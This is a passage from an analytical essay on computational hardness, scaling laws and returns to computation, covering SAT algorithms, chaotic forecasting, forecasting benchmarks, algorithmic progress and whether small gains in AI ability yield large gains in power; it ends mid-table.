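Random choices can also save time. In 1999 Uwe Schöning described a method for 3-SAT that begins with a random assignment. It picks a clause that the assignment violates, chooses one of the clause's three variables at random and flips it. After $3n$ flips without success it starts again. If a solution exists, at least one of the three variables differs from its value in that solution, so each flip has at least a one-in-three chance of moving closer to it. About $(4/3)^n$ attempts are enough, ignoring polynomial factors. In $2^{100}$ steps, the method can handle about 240 variables, compared with 144 for the 1985 algorithm. A failed search does not prove that there is no solution, but more attempts make the chance of a mistake as small as the user likes.

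Most theorists believe that random choices never reduce the time a problem needs from exponential to polynomial. In 2011 Robin Moser and Dominik Scheder came arbitrarily close to Schöning's running time with an algorithm that makes no random choices.

Specialised methods exploit regularities that a general method ignores. Most modern SAT solvers guess values, follow the consequences, and when they reach a contradiction, record its cause as a new clause. This approach can take exponentially long on constraints about whether sums are odd or even, while solving them as simultaneous equations takes polynomial time. Writing a separate solver for each kind of formula used to cost too much. Green and colleagues had an AI coding agent write solvers for 189 families of formulas, each grouped by common origin. A solver cost $37 on average and took an hour and a half to produce.

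The specialists were on average five times faster than the best of four competition-winning solvers on formulas the agent had not seen, including the time to check their answers. They were at least 100 times faster in 14% of families. One specialist detects formulas that require more rooks than the rows of a chessboard can hold, and refutes them by counting. A solver assembled from more than a hundred early versions of the specialists won the SAT track of the 2026 SAT Competition.

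The specialists used known algorithms, so this was an advance in applying existing knowledge with little effort. The specialists were also fragile. In one family, a test formula had renamed variables and reordered clauses, and none of the agent's examples had been changed this way. The specialist's score on that family was 10,000 times worse than the general solver's.

Changing the problem may be the most useful way around hardness, and complexity theory does not cover it. A commenter on the suitcase essay observes that travellers whose things do not fit leave something behind or buy more luggage. In Gwern's example, a self-driving car that sees less well than a person can carry a laser scanner. These options depend on what an agent can afford and is allowed to change, so an agent with more money and authority has more ways around a hard problem than an equally intelligent agent without them.

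### Where approximation fails

Problems that are equally hard to solve exactly can differ greatly in how hard they are to approximate. Theorists learned this mostly from the PCP (probabilistically checkable proofs) theorem of 1992. A reader normally has to check every line of a proof, because one false step can ruin it. The theorem shows that anyone with a proof that a problem in NP has a solution can rewrite it, with only polynomial growth in length, so that a checker needs to read only a fixed number of randomly chosen symbols, however long the proof is. The checker will accept every correct proof and reject any false one at least half the time.

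These spot checks can be written as the clauses of a formula. If the original problem has a solution, some assignment satisfies every clause; otherwise, every assignment violates at least a fixed fraction of the clauses. An efficient algorithm that always satisfied nearly as many clauses as possible could tell the two cases apart, and so could solve every problem in NP.

In 3-SAT, a clause with three different variables fails for only one of their eight possible settings, so an assignment chosen by tossing coins satisfies seven eighths of the clauses on average. Johan Håstad proved in 1997 that if P differs from NP, no polynomial-time algorithm, whoever designs it, can guarantee a larger fixed fraction, even on formulas where some assignment satisfies every clause.

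The limits for the travelling salesman problem depend on what distances are allowed. If they can be arbitrary numbers, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a tour within any fixed multiple of the shortest, again assuming that P differs from NP. If a detour is never shorter than the direct route, a method from 1976 guarantees a tour at most 50% longer than the shortest, and Marek Karpinski, Michael Lampis and Richard Schmied proved in 2013 that no efficient algorithm can guarantee better than about 0.8%. With straight-line distances on a flat map, efficient algorithms can get as close to the shortest tour as the user wants. The world tour is within 0.05% of the shortest, which the 0.8% limit doesn't rule out because that limit applies to guarantees covering every possible map.

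### Random formulas near the threshold

Random 3-SAT shows that typical formulas can be hard, not just rare worst cases. Each clause in a random formula contains three randomly chosen variables, each negated with probability one half. With few clauses per variable, almost every formula has many solutions, and solvers find one quickly. With many clauses per variable, almost every formula contains contradictions that solvers soon run into. Formulas change from mostly solvable to mostly unsolvable at about 4.26 clauses per variable, and solvers have to do the most work there. *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs* (2026) shows this peak in formulas of only 75 variables by counting how many guesses a standard solver makes.

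Some formulas are even harder than these. *Targeting Clause Type Distributions* (Schwardt and Budich, 2026) reports that survey propagation, a method from statistical physics, can solve random formulas with more than 100,000 variables just below the threshold. To make harder ones, physicists pick a solution in advance and generate only clauses that it satisfies. A solver can often detect this hidden solution, because a variable that is true in it tends to appear more often without negation. For the hardest formulas, physicists remove this clue by balancing the clauses so that the solution makes exactly half of their entries true overall.

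On the hardest formulas of this kind, methods had improved little for decades and could handle only around 500 variables. Schwardt and Budich raised that limit to about 1,500. Older search programs try only to reduce the number of violated clauses, and get trapped among assignments that violate just a few. Schwardt and Budich's program also counts how many clauses have one, two or three true entries, and steers towards a target mix. The right target is unknown, but there are only about $n^2$ to try, where $n$ is the number of variables. The running time still grows exponentially once $n$ passes about 500.

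A clever idea can help far more than hardware here. In *Advancing Stochastic 3-SAT Solvers by Dissipating Oversatisfied Constraints* (2025), the physicists Schwardt and Budich measured how quickly the chance of success falls as formulas grow. It fell exponentially for both an established program and their new one, but at very different rates. On the hardest fifth of their test formulas, each extra variable cut the established program's chance by about 3% and the new program's by about 0.06%, a rate 50 times lower. With 1,000 times more attempts, the established program could manage about 230 more variables and the new one about 11,500.

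Theorists have an explanation that covers many, but not all, of the methods that fail near the threshold. *Searching for (sharp) thresholds in random structures* (2024) describes the "overlap gap property" of some random problems, in which two solutions can be very similar or very different but never moderately different. Suppose an algorithm's answer changes only slightly when its input does. If one replaces the clauses of a formula one at a time until the formula is entirely new, the answer should change gradually from the old solution to an unrelated one. At some point it would have to be moderately different from the old solution, which the gap rules out, so the algorithm must fail on at least one of the formulas. This argument rules out whole classes of algorithms, provided the gap also separates solutions of the successive formulas.

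As clauses are added, formulas with many variables per clause become hard to solve well before they stop having solutions, so *The Overlap Gap Property* (2021) doubts that the satisfiability threshold itself causes the hardness. But random systems of odd-or-even constraints can also have an overlap gap, and ordinary algebra solves them in polynomial time. The gap is therefore good evidence that methods that improve an answer step by step will fail, but much weaker evidence that an unfamiliar kind of algorithm would.

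### How common are the hard cases?

A complexity theorist who replied to Gwern accepted the standard objections about worst cases, constant factors and unproved conjectures, but held that many problems are hard in practice and that theory gives good reasons to expect this. The theorist's example was working out who wins, and by how much, from a randomly chosen Go position, which a quantum computer the size of the galaxy might not manage before the heat death of the universe. A superintelligence could still beat people easily at Go without playing perfectly. The theorist concluded only that it would not be omnipotent and might, for instance, be unable to predict how the world would respond to its political manoeuvres.

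Few people need to evaluate random Go positions, and Gwern, following John von Neumann, expects agents to control processes they cannot predict. The theorist answered that Go is intractable rather than unstable, and that hard problems arise naturally and cannot always be avoided. Nobody has measured how often they arise. Industry's successes with solvers are a biased sample, because engineers give a solver the problems they expect it to solve and redesign or abandon the rest.

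Outside engineering, Heylighen (2026) argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that real decisions involve so many interacting variables that no physically possible computer could evaluate all the outcomes. Heylighen concludes that nobody can write down a complete utility function, a formula that scores every outcome, and that an AI that single-mindedly pursues one is therefore impossible. The number of outcomes is a weak reason to call such an AI impossible. The Korean bar problem has more tours than any computer could examine, yet the team found the shortest, and an AI could also pursue an approximate score. Heylighen's stronger reason is that people do not know how to measure elegance or safety, or how much weight to give each, so the formula would lack its inputs however fast the computer was.

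### Chaos and the price of a longer forecast

In a chaotic system, small differences in the starting state grow exponentially. Let $e_0$ be the error in today's measurements, and $T$ the time in which an error doubles. After $t$ days the error is

$$e(t) = e_0\,2^{t/T}.$$

A forecast stops being useful when the error reaches some level $E$. Solving for the time at which that happens gives the range of the forecast:

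$$t^* = T\log_2\frac{E}{e_0}.$$

Measurements that are 1,000 times more precise divide $e_0$ by 1,000 and so add $T\log_2 1000$, or about $10T$, to the range. If errors double every two days, that is about 20 days, and another thousandfold improvement would add another 20. Similarly, 1,000 times more computation adds only about 10 to the largest $n$ for which one can solve a $2^n$ problem. But in forecasting the scarce input is data, so a forecaster with perfect software and unlimited computers would still be limited by $e_0$.

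In the atmosphere, each improvement in measurement may extend the forecast by less than the one before. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz pointed out in 1969 that errors on small scales, such as the position of a single cloud, grow much faster than errors in the position of a storm system. Better instruments confine the remaining error to those smaller scales, where it grows back faster. If, for example, the first halving of the error adds two days to the forecast and each later halving adds only 80% as much as the one before, the total gain can never exceed ten days, however precise the data. Meteorologists have usually put the limit for forecasting day-to-day weather at about two weeks.

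Recent AI forecasts show how much room for improvement there was below that limit. In 2023 Google DeepMind's GraphCast beat the leading physics-based forecast on about 90% of 1,380 measures of the weather up to ten days ahead. On one standard measure, the height at which air pressure falls to half its surface value, its errors were roughly 10% smaller. If errors double every two days, that adds about seven hours of range. The gain for hurricanes was larger. In June 2025 the company reported that a newer model predicted a storm's position five days ahead about as accurately as a leading set of physics-based forecasts did three and a half days ahead. By the same formula, cutting the measurement errors by about 40% would also add a day and a half.

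But the weather instruments had not improved. The AI models were trained on decades of past weather and started from essentially the same observations as the older models, so the older models' approximations must have been making their forecasts less accurate. A better method can reduce this kind of error until only the error from the data remains.

It is not certain where that point lies. In 2025 Trent Vonich and Gregory Hakim adjusted GraphCast's starting data until its forecasts matched the weather that followed, and found that the forecasts stayed useful for more than 30 days. The adjustments required knowing the later weather, so nobody could issue such a forecast in advance. AI weather models may also understate how fast the smallest errors grow. The result still suggests that good enough starting data could keep forecasts useful for longer than the two-week rule implies.

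### Forecasting what people will do

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor similarly argue, in a passage quoted on economist Noah Smith's blog, Noahpinion, that many important tasks have a high "irreducible error", caused by randomness in the events themselves, and that people are already close to it. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams using simple software, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections.

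The usual way to score forecasts makes the claim precise. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower is better. If an event's true probability, given everything that anyone could know at the time, is $p$, and a forecaster says $q$, the expected score is

$$p(1-p) + (q-p)^2.$$

Only the second term depends on skill. For an event with a true probability of 70%, a perfect forecaster can expect a Brier score of 0.21, which is less than 5% better than the 0.22 expected by someone who says 60%. But if the other forecaster offers fair odds at 60%, the perfect forecaster can bet on the event and expect a profit of about 17% of the stake. So a small advantage in Brier score can be valuable even when forecasters are close to the irreducible error.

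AI forecasters have been catching up with the best human forecasters. ForecastBench, an ongoing test by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares language models with superforecasters, people with outstanding records of accuracy. In October 2025 the superforecasters' average score was 0.081 and the best model's was 0.101, where lower is better. The models were improving by about 0.016 a year, and at that rate they would match the superforecasters around the end of 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction allows for a tie. It would be supported if the models then levelled off, and a clear lead for the models over many questions would count against it.

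The irreducible error is also not fixed, because the probability $p$ depends on the information available. An election that is a coin toss to someone with three opinion polls may be fairly predictable to someone with three hundred. An AI system that reads every local newspaper might reduce an error that looks irreducible to a team of twelve people, but it could not remove the part that depends on decisions nobody has made yet.

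### Is there a ceiling on intelligence?

François Chollet, an AI researcher who designs tests of machine intelligence, thinks intelligence has a ceiling. In posts from March 2026 that Noahpinion quotes, he describes intelligence as "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound". In his earlier work, the ratio is how efficiently a system turns experience into skill at new tasks. He compares raising it to making a ball rounder rather than a tower taller, since a nearly perfect sphere can't get much rounder. He thinks clever people are close to the bound but not quite at it. Machines have other advantages, such as speed and memory, but he thinks people can get most of these from external tools.

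Some tasks have such a bound. For example, telling a fair coin from one that lands heads 60% of the time takes about 265 tosses, if the number of tosses is fixed in advance and the answer may be wrong only 5% of the time in either case. A competent statistician already knows the best test, and a superintelligence could not do it with 100 tosses. But most tasks have no formula for the bound, so nobody knows how close people are to it. In 2020, weather forecasters had no obvious sign that their observations would support hurricane forecasts a day and a half further ahead.

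Smith takes the possibility of a ceiling seriously, and suggested in 2025 that people may already be near the maximum at tasks such as deciding where to have lunch. But he doubts that people with tools can match a machine at everything, because there may be "cloud laws", regularities too complicated for anyone to hold in mind or explain to a colleague but regular enough for a machine to use. His main example is language. Linguists spent decades looking for simple rules that would let a computer converse, with little success. Language models then learned to converse from examples, although nobody can write down what they learned.

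If cloud laws are common, some error that looks irreducible is error that only people cannot reduce. Noahpinion suggests looking for these laws in economics, politics and turbulence. Language may be a misleading precedent, though. People have to understand one another, so language must contain regularities that a brain can learn, and the internet supplies trillions of words of it. Financial crises and wars need not contain such regularities, and history supplies only a few hundred examples, most of them under conditions that no longer exist.

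## How much performance does more computation buy?

Complexity theory studies how much computation is needed to guarantee a correct answer. Engineers can also measure how much better a program performs on bigger computers. In most fields where someone has recorded this, each tenfold increase in computation has improved performance by about the same amount, so each additional unit of computation has helped less than the last. Better methods have often mattered as much as bigger computers. The same results can also look like slow progress or explosive growth, depending on the units used to measure performance.

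### Five fields up to 2021

Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, collected records from five fields: chess programs, Go programs, the US weather service's temperature forecasts, a regular contest to predict protein shapes, and the oil company BP's exploratory offshore wells. For each field, they fitted a straight line to performance against the logarithm of computing power. A good fit means that each tenfold increase in computing power adds about the same amount of performance.

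| Field | Change with ten times more computing power | Share of variation that computing explains | Observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 more Elo points | 88% | 31 |
| Go | 246 more Elo points | 49% | 104 |
| Temperature three days ahead | error smaller by 0.33 °F | 94% | 22 |
| Protein folding | 6.7 more points out of 100 | 87% | 5 |
| BP's offshore wells | success rate higher by 43 percentage points | 85% | 33 |

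(Elo is a rating system for players. A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of games.)

Thompson and colleagues also fitted power laws, in which output grows as computing power raised to a fixed exponent. The exponents ranged from 0.02 for temperature a week ahead to 0.11 for oil, while estimates for ordinary physical capital, such as factories, run from 0.25 to 0.4. With an exponent of 0.05, ten times more computing power raises output by only 12%. But an input that doubles every year still raises output by 3.5% a year at that exponent. Steeply diminishing returns to computation are therefore compatible with steady progress over time, as long as somebody keeps multiplying the computation. (For chess and Go the exponent means little, because Elo has no true zero. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would change the exponent without changing the result of any game.)

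Thompson and colleagues have a good reason to think that computing power caused much of the improvement. Before asking for a bigger computer, for example, weather forecasters test whether a model does better when it runs for twice as long. The percentages in the table are less convincing. Programmers were improving their algorithms during the same decades, and fitting a straight line against computing power attributes to it the effects of anything else that improved at the same time. In chess the algorithms must have contributed a great deal. According to a test that the paper cites, a modern chess program running on a 1994 home computer would play at the level of Garry Kasparov, the world champion IBM needed its Deep Blue supercomputer to beat.

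The oil result is the weakest. BP's computers became about 200,000 times more powerful between 1999 and 2020, which at 43 points per tenfold increase should have raised the success rate by about 228 percentage points. The estimate makes sense only together with a second one, that the success rate would otherwise have fallen by 14 points a year as the easy wells ran out. Separating two large trends that nearly cancel out is difficult with 33 observations from one company. The study was meant to cover three more companies, but two had too few data points and the third's figures looked implausible.

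### What changed in protein folding and weather

The protein estimate is based on five systems, because only five of about 200 papers reported enough to work out how much computation their systems had used. The systems that used more computation also tended to use newer methods. In the contest's hardest category, the typical score rose from just under 60 for Google DeepMind's first AlphaFold in 2018 to 87 for AlphaFold 2 in 2020. At 6.7 points per tenfold increase, that gain would have taken more than 10,000 times as much computation if nothing else had changed. But DeepMind had also redesigned the network, and five data points are too few to separate the effect of the redesign from the effect of more computation.

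Once the design was fixed, further computation improved accuracy much less. OpenFold, an academic reconstruction of AlphaFold 2, reached about 90% of its final accuracy in the first 3% of its training time.

The score has also become less useful. If it kept rising at the old rate, two more tenfold increases in computation would take AlphaFold 2 past the maximum of 100. DeepMind turned to other goals. By 2022 it had published predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins, and in 2024 it released AlphaFold 3, which predicts how proteins fit together with DNA and drug molecules. A plot of the old score would show progress stopping at about the time the method became widely useful.

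In weather forecasting, a new method improved accuracy while using far less computation per forecast. Physics-based models divide the atmosphere into boxes, and halving the size of the boxes in all three dimensions multiplies the work by eight. GraphCast, an AI model that beat the leading physics-based model in 2023, makes a ten-day forecast in under a minute on a single machine, while the physics-based model runs on a supercomputer. Training GraphCast took about four weeks on 32 specialised chips. These figures leave out the large amount of computation used to produce its training data, which consisted of decades of past weather reconstructed by physics-based models on supercomputers, but that computation was needed only once.

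### Scaling laws and the scaling paradox

The most precise measurements come from language models. During pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token in a text. Its loss, which is lower when it predicts better, is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to each token that actually came next (Raschka 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*).

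In 2020 researchers at OpenAI found that loss fell along a smooth curve as they increased the computation $C$ used in training. Such regularities are called scaling laws. This one was

$$L(C) = a\,C^{-0.05},$$

where $a$ is a constant. Ten times more computation multiplies the loss by $10^{-0.05}$, or 0.89, an 11% reduction. A thousand times more reduces it by 29%. To halve the loss, $C$ has to grow by a factor of $2^{1/0.05} = 2^{20}$, which is about a million.

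The philosopher Toby Ord describes the resulting puzzle in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025). AI companies celebrated scaling laws and spent billions because of them, but the laws describe terrible returns. GPT-3 used about 70 times as much computation as GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 70 times as much again. In most other activities, people would expect 70 times the resources to bring a visible improvement, and would think something was going wrong if they needed such increases. Ord answers that the returns are indeed poor, but that companies had a lot of room to increase spending and that the benefits may grow much faster than the technical measures. A small reduction in loss may be worth a great deal if it lets a model do a job that the previous one could not.

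People in AI often use "diminishing returns" to mean results that fall short of what the scaling law predicted, and Gwern prefers this meaning in *Scaling 'Diminishing Returns'*. By the ordinary definition, returns to computation were diminishing all along, even when each new model performed exactly as the law predicted.

How bad the returns look also depends on whether one counts all of the loss or only the part that can be reduced. Some of it is irreducible, because writers make choices that nothing earlier in the text determines. Researchers at DeepMind allowed for this in 2022 by fitting a curve with a floor. By their estimates, halving the part of the loss above the floor takes about 90 times more computation, and a later correction of their fit lowers that to about 50. Halving the total loss soon becomes impossible, because half of it would be below the floor. Both calculations are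 correct, but saying that halving the error takes a million times more computation makes the returns look much worse than saying that halving the avoidable error takes 50 times more.

Small changes in loss can also correspond to large changes in prediction. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) reports the losses of OpenAI's models on a fixed set of text from the company's codebase. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Pachocki says that a recent model began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics at a loss of about 0.76. The fall from 0.91 to 0.76 raised the typical probability of the correct token only from about 40% to 47%. But the probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the newer model typically assigns a 100-token passage $e^{15}$, or about three million, times the probability that GPT-4 does.

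### Computation spent while answering

Developers can also spend more computation each time a model answers a question. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, writes out a long chain of reasoning before answering. In OpenAI's chart, o1's accuracy on a competition exam for strong high-school mathematicians rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the computation spent on answering. Ord points out that the logarithmic scale hides how much computation this takes, because each equal step in accuracy requires multiplying the computation again. o1's successor, o3, showed the same pattern in a test at the end of 2024. An early version scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation.

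Repeated attempts behave differently. If each independent attempt at a problem succeeds with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

If $p$ is 0.1%, ten attempts give a 1% chance of success, 100 give 9.5%, 1,000 give 63%, and 10,000 make success almost certain. The returns to extra attempts are nearly constant at first and disappear once success is nearly certain. In 2024, Bradley Brown and colleagues gave a DeepSeek coding model up to 250 attempts at each of a set of real software repairs. The share of repairs with at least one correct attempt rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250. These successes are only useful if something, such as automatic tests, can pick out the correct attempt. Problems whose answers are easy to check, such as those in NP, therefore benefit much more from extra attempts than problems whose answers are hard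 to judge.

A test with many problems usually shows slow, smooth gains from extra attempts, even though each problem follows the formula above. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues explained why in 2025. The problems have very different values of $p$, and after the easier ones are solved, the remaining gains come from problems with tiny chances of success. The shape of the curve therefore depends on the mixture of problems in the test.

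Pretraining loss can also fail to reflect much of what reasoning models can do. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026) compares losses with a capability index, which combines many tests into one number. Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, was the first author of OpenAI's 2020 paper on scaling laws.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
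| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 is clearly the best of the four at predicting text, but o1 and o3 score higher on the index. Their lead comes from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for good answers, and from the reasoning they write before answering. GPT-4o and o3 would look almost the same in a study that measured only pretraining loss.

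### Gains from better algorithms

Researchers measure algorithmic efficiency by how much less computation a given result takes each year. An older estimate, for 2012 to 2023, was that the computation needed fell by a factor of three each year. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, put the factor at about six. They placed models and tests on a common scale, so that they could compare models with no tests in common, and then estimated how quickly the computation needed for a given capability had fallen. If it falls by a factor of six each year, a result that took $10^{25}$ operations would take less than $5 \times 10^{22}$ three years later.

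MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates a factor of 16 to 60 per year by tracking the models that reached each capability level with the least computation so far. A commenter on the essay's forum copy replied that Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3 account for most of the difference. Their developers are widely thought to have made up for inefficient methods with enormous amounts of computation, so later models could easily match them with much less. The higher figure is therefore probably a better guide to how fast followers can catch up with an inefficient leader than to how fast the best methods improve.

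Ord objects that better algorithms change only the constant $a$ in the scaling law. If loss falls as $C^{-0.05}$, halving it still takes a million times more computation, however little the starting point now needs. That is right, but the constant matters a lot when it changes this quickly. Cutting the computation needed sixfold every year reduces it by a factor of a million in less than eight years. If the computation available also grows fourfold each year, the rate that Ord quotes, the two together reach a factor of a million in a little over four years.

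By 2026, algorithms seem to have become the larger source of progress. Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of capabilities in recent years, and that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than $10^{26}$ operations in training. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) cites a clarification that this total includes reinforcement learning. Ord puts GPT-4, released in 2023, at about $2 \times 10^{25}$ operations. Under the 2020 scaling law, five times GPT-4's computation would lower the loss by only about 8%, so more computation alone cannot explain the difference between GPT-4 and a model from 2026. A forum essay, *My picture of the present in AI*, contains a guess that algorithms account for 60% to 80% of overall progress.

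Computation still matters, because researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, and these need computers too. Kaplan still calls computation "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Some measured algorithmic progress comes from computation that companies used for experiments instead of the final training run.

### Why "diminishing" depends on the scale

Chess makes the problem of scale easy to see. If one player's rating is $d$ points higher than another's, the Elo system predicts that the odds of the stronger player winning are

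$$10^{d/400} \text{ to } 1.$$

Elo is a logarithm of playing strength, where doubling a player's strength doubles its odds of beating any given opponent. According to Thompson and colleagues, chess programs gained an average of 37.6 Elo points a year over six decades. This progress is linear in Elo but exponential in strength, because gaining 37.6 points multiplies the odds by 1.24, so strength grew by about 24% a year.

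Returns to computation also depend on the scale used to measure performance. Ten times more computation adds 242 Elo points, which multiplies the odds of winning by about four. Elo grows with the logarithm of computation, while the odds grow roughly as computation to the power of 0.6. Returns diminish on both scales, but much more slowly when measured by the odds. With 1,000 times more computation, a program that had been evenly matched with its opponent would have odds of about 65 to 1.

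The two best-known measures of general AI progress differ in a similar way. The research group Epoch AI publishes a capabilities index based on the method of Ho and colleagues. Since September 2024, the best score on it has risen in a nearly straight line, by about 14 points a year. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the time a skilled person needs for tasks the model can complete half the time. Time horizons have grown exponentially. According to *METR Time Horizons*, a forum essay, computation and time horizons both historically grew by a factor of three to four each year. If output is the length of task a model can handle, and computation is credited with the whole gain, returns to computation were roughly constant over that period. Better algorithms also contributed, so the return to computation alone was lower.

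Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that neither graph shows the true growth in capability. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, had a time horizon of 719 minutes. If minutes measured capability directly, this update would be a bigger advance than everything from the first computer to Opus 4.5. Lewis suggests that the time people need for a task grows exponentially with its difficulty, which would make the logarithm of the time horizon a better measure of ability. But the index has no natural unit either. It assumes that a model's score on any test follows an S-shaped curve as its capability increases, and this assumption determines how large the gap between two models appears. Ho and colleagues' method made the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 about twice as large as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, although many users had felt the opposite.

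One candidate for a natural scale is the logarithm of computation, because a model's chance of completing a given task tends to rise along a symmetrical S-curve when computation is plotted logarithmically, and along a lopsided one when it isn't. That makes the logarithm convenient, but doesn't show how valuable each step is. Winning odds are a stronger candidate in games, where winning is the whole point, but they don't carry over well to anything else. A pupil who gets six answers out of ten right has 2.25 times the odds of a correct answer of one who gets four, but nobody would call the first pupil 2.25 times better at mathematics. Lewis thinks economic measures are the least bad choice, since people at least know why they care about them.

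### Do the tests produce the curves?

Another objection is that the people who design benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) largely determine the shape of the results. They leave out problems that every current model can solve and add harder ones so that the test stays useful for longer. If the hardest problems are much harder than the rest, scores will level off near the top even if models keep improving at the same rate.

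*AI benchmarking has a Y axis problem*, another forum essay, gives the example of FrontierMath, a set of 300 difficult mathematics problems. A gain of 20 percentage points might mean that a model has become much better at mathematics in general, or that it has learned one skill that lets it solve 60 similar problems, and it is impossible to tell which from the score alone. Combining many benchmarks does not necessarily help, because their designers tend to respond to the same models at the same time.

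The objection also applies to claims of acceleration. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) finds strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributes it to reasoning models. Lewis points out that many new benchmarks for mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning appeared at about the same time as those models. He estimates that the newer benchmarks separate models of similar ability about 1.5 times more sharply than the older ones, which could make steady progress look faster. He calls the evidence for this far from conclusive.

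But some of the measurements, such as degrees of temperature error and loss on a fixed text, do not depend on a changing set of test questions. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) find that the loss in OpenAI's data fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 and by about 0.156 a year from February 2026, about seven times as fast. New benchmarks cannot explain the acceleration, but a change in the training data might explain part of it, since the fixed text is code and a model trained on more code will predict code better. As Raschka notes, OpenAI did not plot the losses against training computation, so outsiders cannot tell whether the company got better returns on computation or used more of it.

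### Is complexity the cause?

Chess comes closest to the mechanism behind the argument for low returns, because the number of positions to search grows exponentially with depth. With ten possible moves at every turn, a thousand times more computation lets a program search only three moves further ahead. If each extra move adds about the same number of Elo points, Elo will rise with the logarithm of computing power, as it did. Real programs skip most of the unpromising moves, but the growth is still exponential.

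The other fields produce similar curves for different reasons. The computation needed for a physics-based weather forecast grows only polynomially, as the cube of the resolution, so ten times more computing power makes the grid boxes a little more than twice as fine. Forecasts still improved slowly, partly because small measurement errors grow exponentially however fine the boxes are. Oil exploration got harder because companies had already drilled the easy wells.

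The power law for language models may come from how rarely some skills are needed, and have nothing to do with difficult searches. Eric Michaud and colleagues suggested in 2023 that a network learns skills roughly in order of how often they help to predict text. Each new skill is needed less often than the last, so learning it lowers the average loss by less. This would produce a power law even if every skill were equally easy to learn. The small exponent would then mostly reflect how rarely people write about difficult things, and a rare skill, such as proving theorems, could be worth more than the common ones learned before it.

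A curve of performance against computation is therefore weak evidence about complexity. A better test is to make the problem larger and measure how much more computation it needs. Andy Jones did this in 2021 with Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. Working out the winner of an arbitrary Hex position is NP-hard as the board grows. Jones trained programs on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9 and found that adding one row and one column multiplied the training computation needed for perfect play by about seven.

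This is the exponential growth in computation that the argument for low returns predicts, though only over a small range of sizes and for one method of training. But Jones also had the programs play one another. On a board of fixed size, a program with twice the training computation of an equally well-designed opponent won about two thirds of the games, until play became nearly perfect. Doubling the computation gave this advantage even though it would not have been enough to master a board one row larger.

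## Do small gains in ability bring large gains in power?

The argument for low returns assumes that an agent able to solve slightly larger problems gains only slightly more. Gwern objects that rewards often depend on being better than a rival, as in Jones's Hex games, so a narrow lead can be worth a great deal.

Gwern gives the example of a shipping company that removes the last 1% or 2% of waste from its planning. Suppose the company keeps $3 of every $100 it takes in. Cutting its costs by 1.5% raises that to about $4.50, so profits grow by about half. This works only while there is waste left to remove. If the routes are already within 0.05% of the best possible, as on the world tour, perfect planning would add about five cents to the $3. And if every competitor buys the same planning software, most of the savings will go to customers.

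### Repetition and compounding

Gwern's main calculation concerns chess. Magnus Carlsen's peak Elo rating was 2882, and Komodo, one of the best programs of 2016, had a rating of 3358. By the Elo formula, a lead of 476 points means odds of about 15 to 1, or an expected score of 0.94 per game if a draw counts as half a win. Ignoring draws, Komodo would therefore win 94% of its games. To win a best-of-five match it needs at least three wins, and with $p = 0.94$ the chance of that is

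$$\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}p^k(1-p)^{5-k} \approx 0.998.$$

Carlsen would win about one game in 16 but only one match in 500. Stafford, in *Superhuman intelligence already exists*, puts the best programs above 3600, and at that rating he would win about one match in 26,000. (Programs get their ratings mostly by playing one another, so their distance from human players is approximate.)

Repetition also magnifies much smaller advantages. A player who wins 55% of games wins 59% of best-of-five matches, about 84% of best-of-101 matches and more than 99.9% of best-of-1,001 matches. This assumes that the games are independent and that nobody is knocked out early, as a firm would be if it went bankrupt in the first round.

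Gwern adds that small advantages multiply when success requires many things to go right. Suppose a project has 100 steps and a mistake at any of them ruins it. Someone who makes a mistake on 2% of steps finishes 13% of such projects, and someone who makes a mistake on 1% finishes 37%. If mistakes can be repaired, the difference is much smaller.

### Brains and careers

A house mouse has about 71 million neurons, a cat 760 million and a person 86 billion. Cats don't seem eleven times as clever as mice, and Gwern infers that each extra neuron added less ability than the one before, up to humans. Even so, humans took over the planet and drove many other species to extinction.

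But neuron numbers explain this poorly, since elephants have about three times as many neurons as people. In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman also point out that modern science and industry arose with the same brains that hunter-gatherers had. They think people's ability to pass on knowledge may matter more than the difference in individual intelligence between a human and a chimpanzee. A modest change in the brain might have made that ability possible, which would support Gwern, but it then took a great many people a very long time to gain much power from the change.

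Gwern makes a similar argument about differences between people. Most people can repeat between three and seven digits backwards, a narrow range, yet differences in ability help determine who gets rich or does leading research. Barak and Edelman answer with data from Ernesto Dal Bó and colleagues on the Swedish army's entrance tests, which have an average score of 5 and a standard deviation of 2.

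| Occupation (Swedish men) | Average score | Annual earnings, thousand kronor |
|---|---|---|
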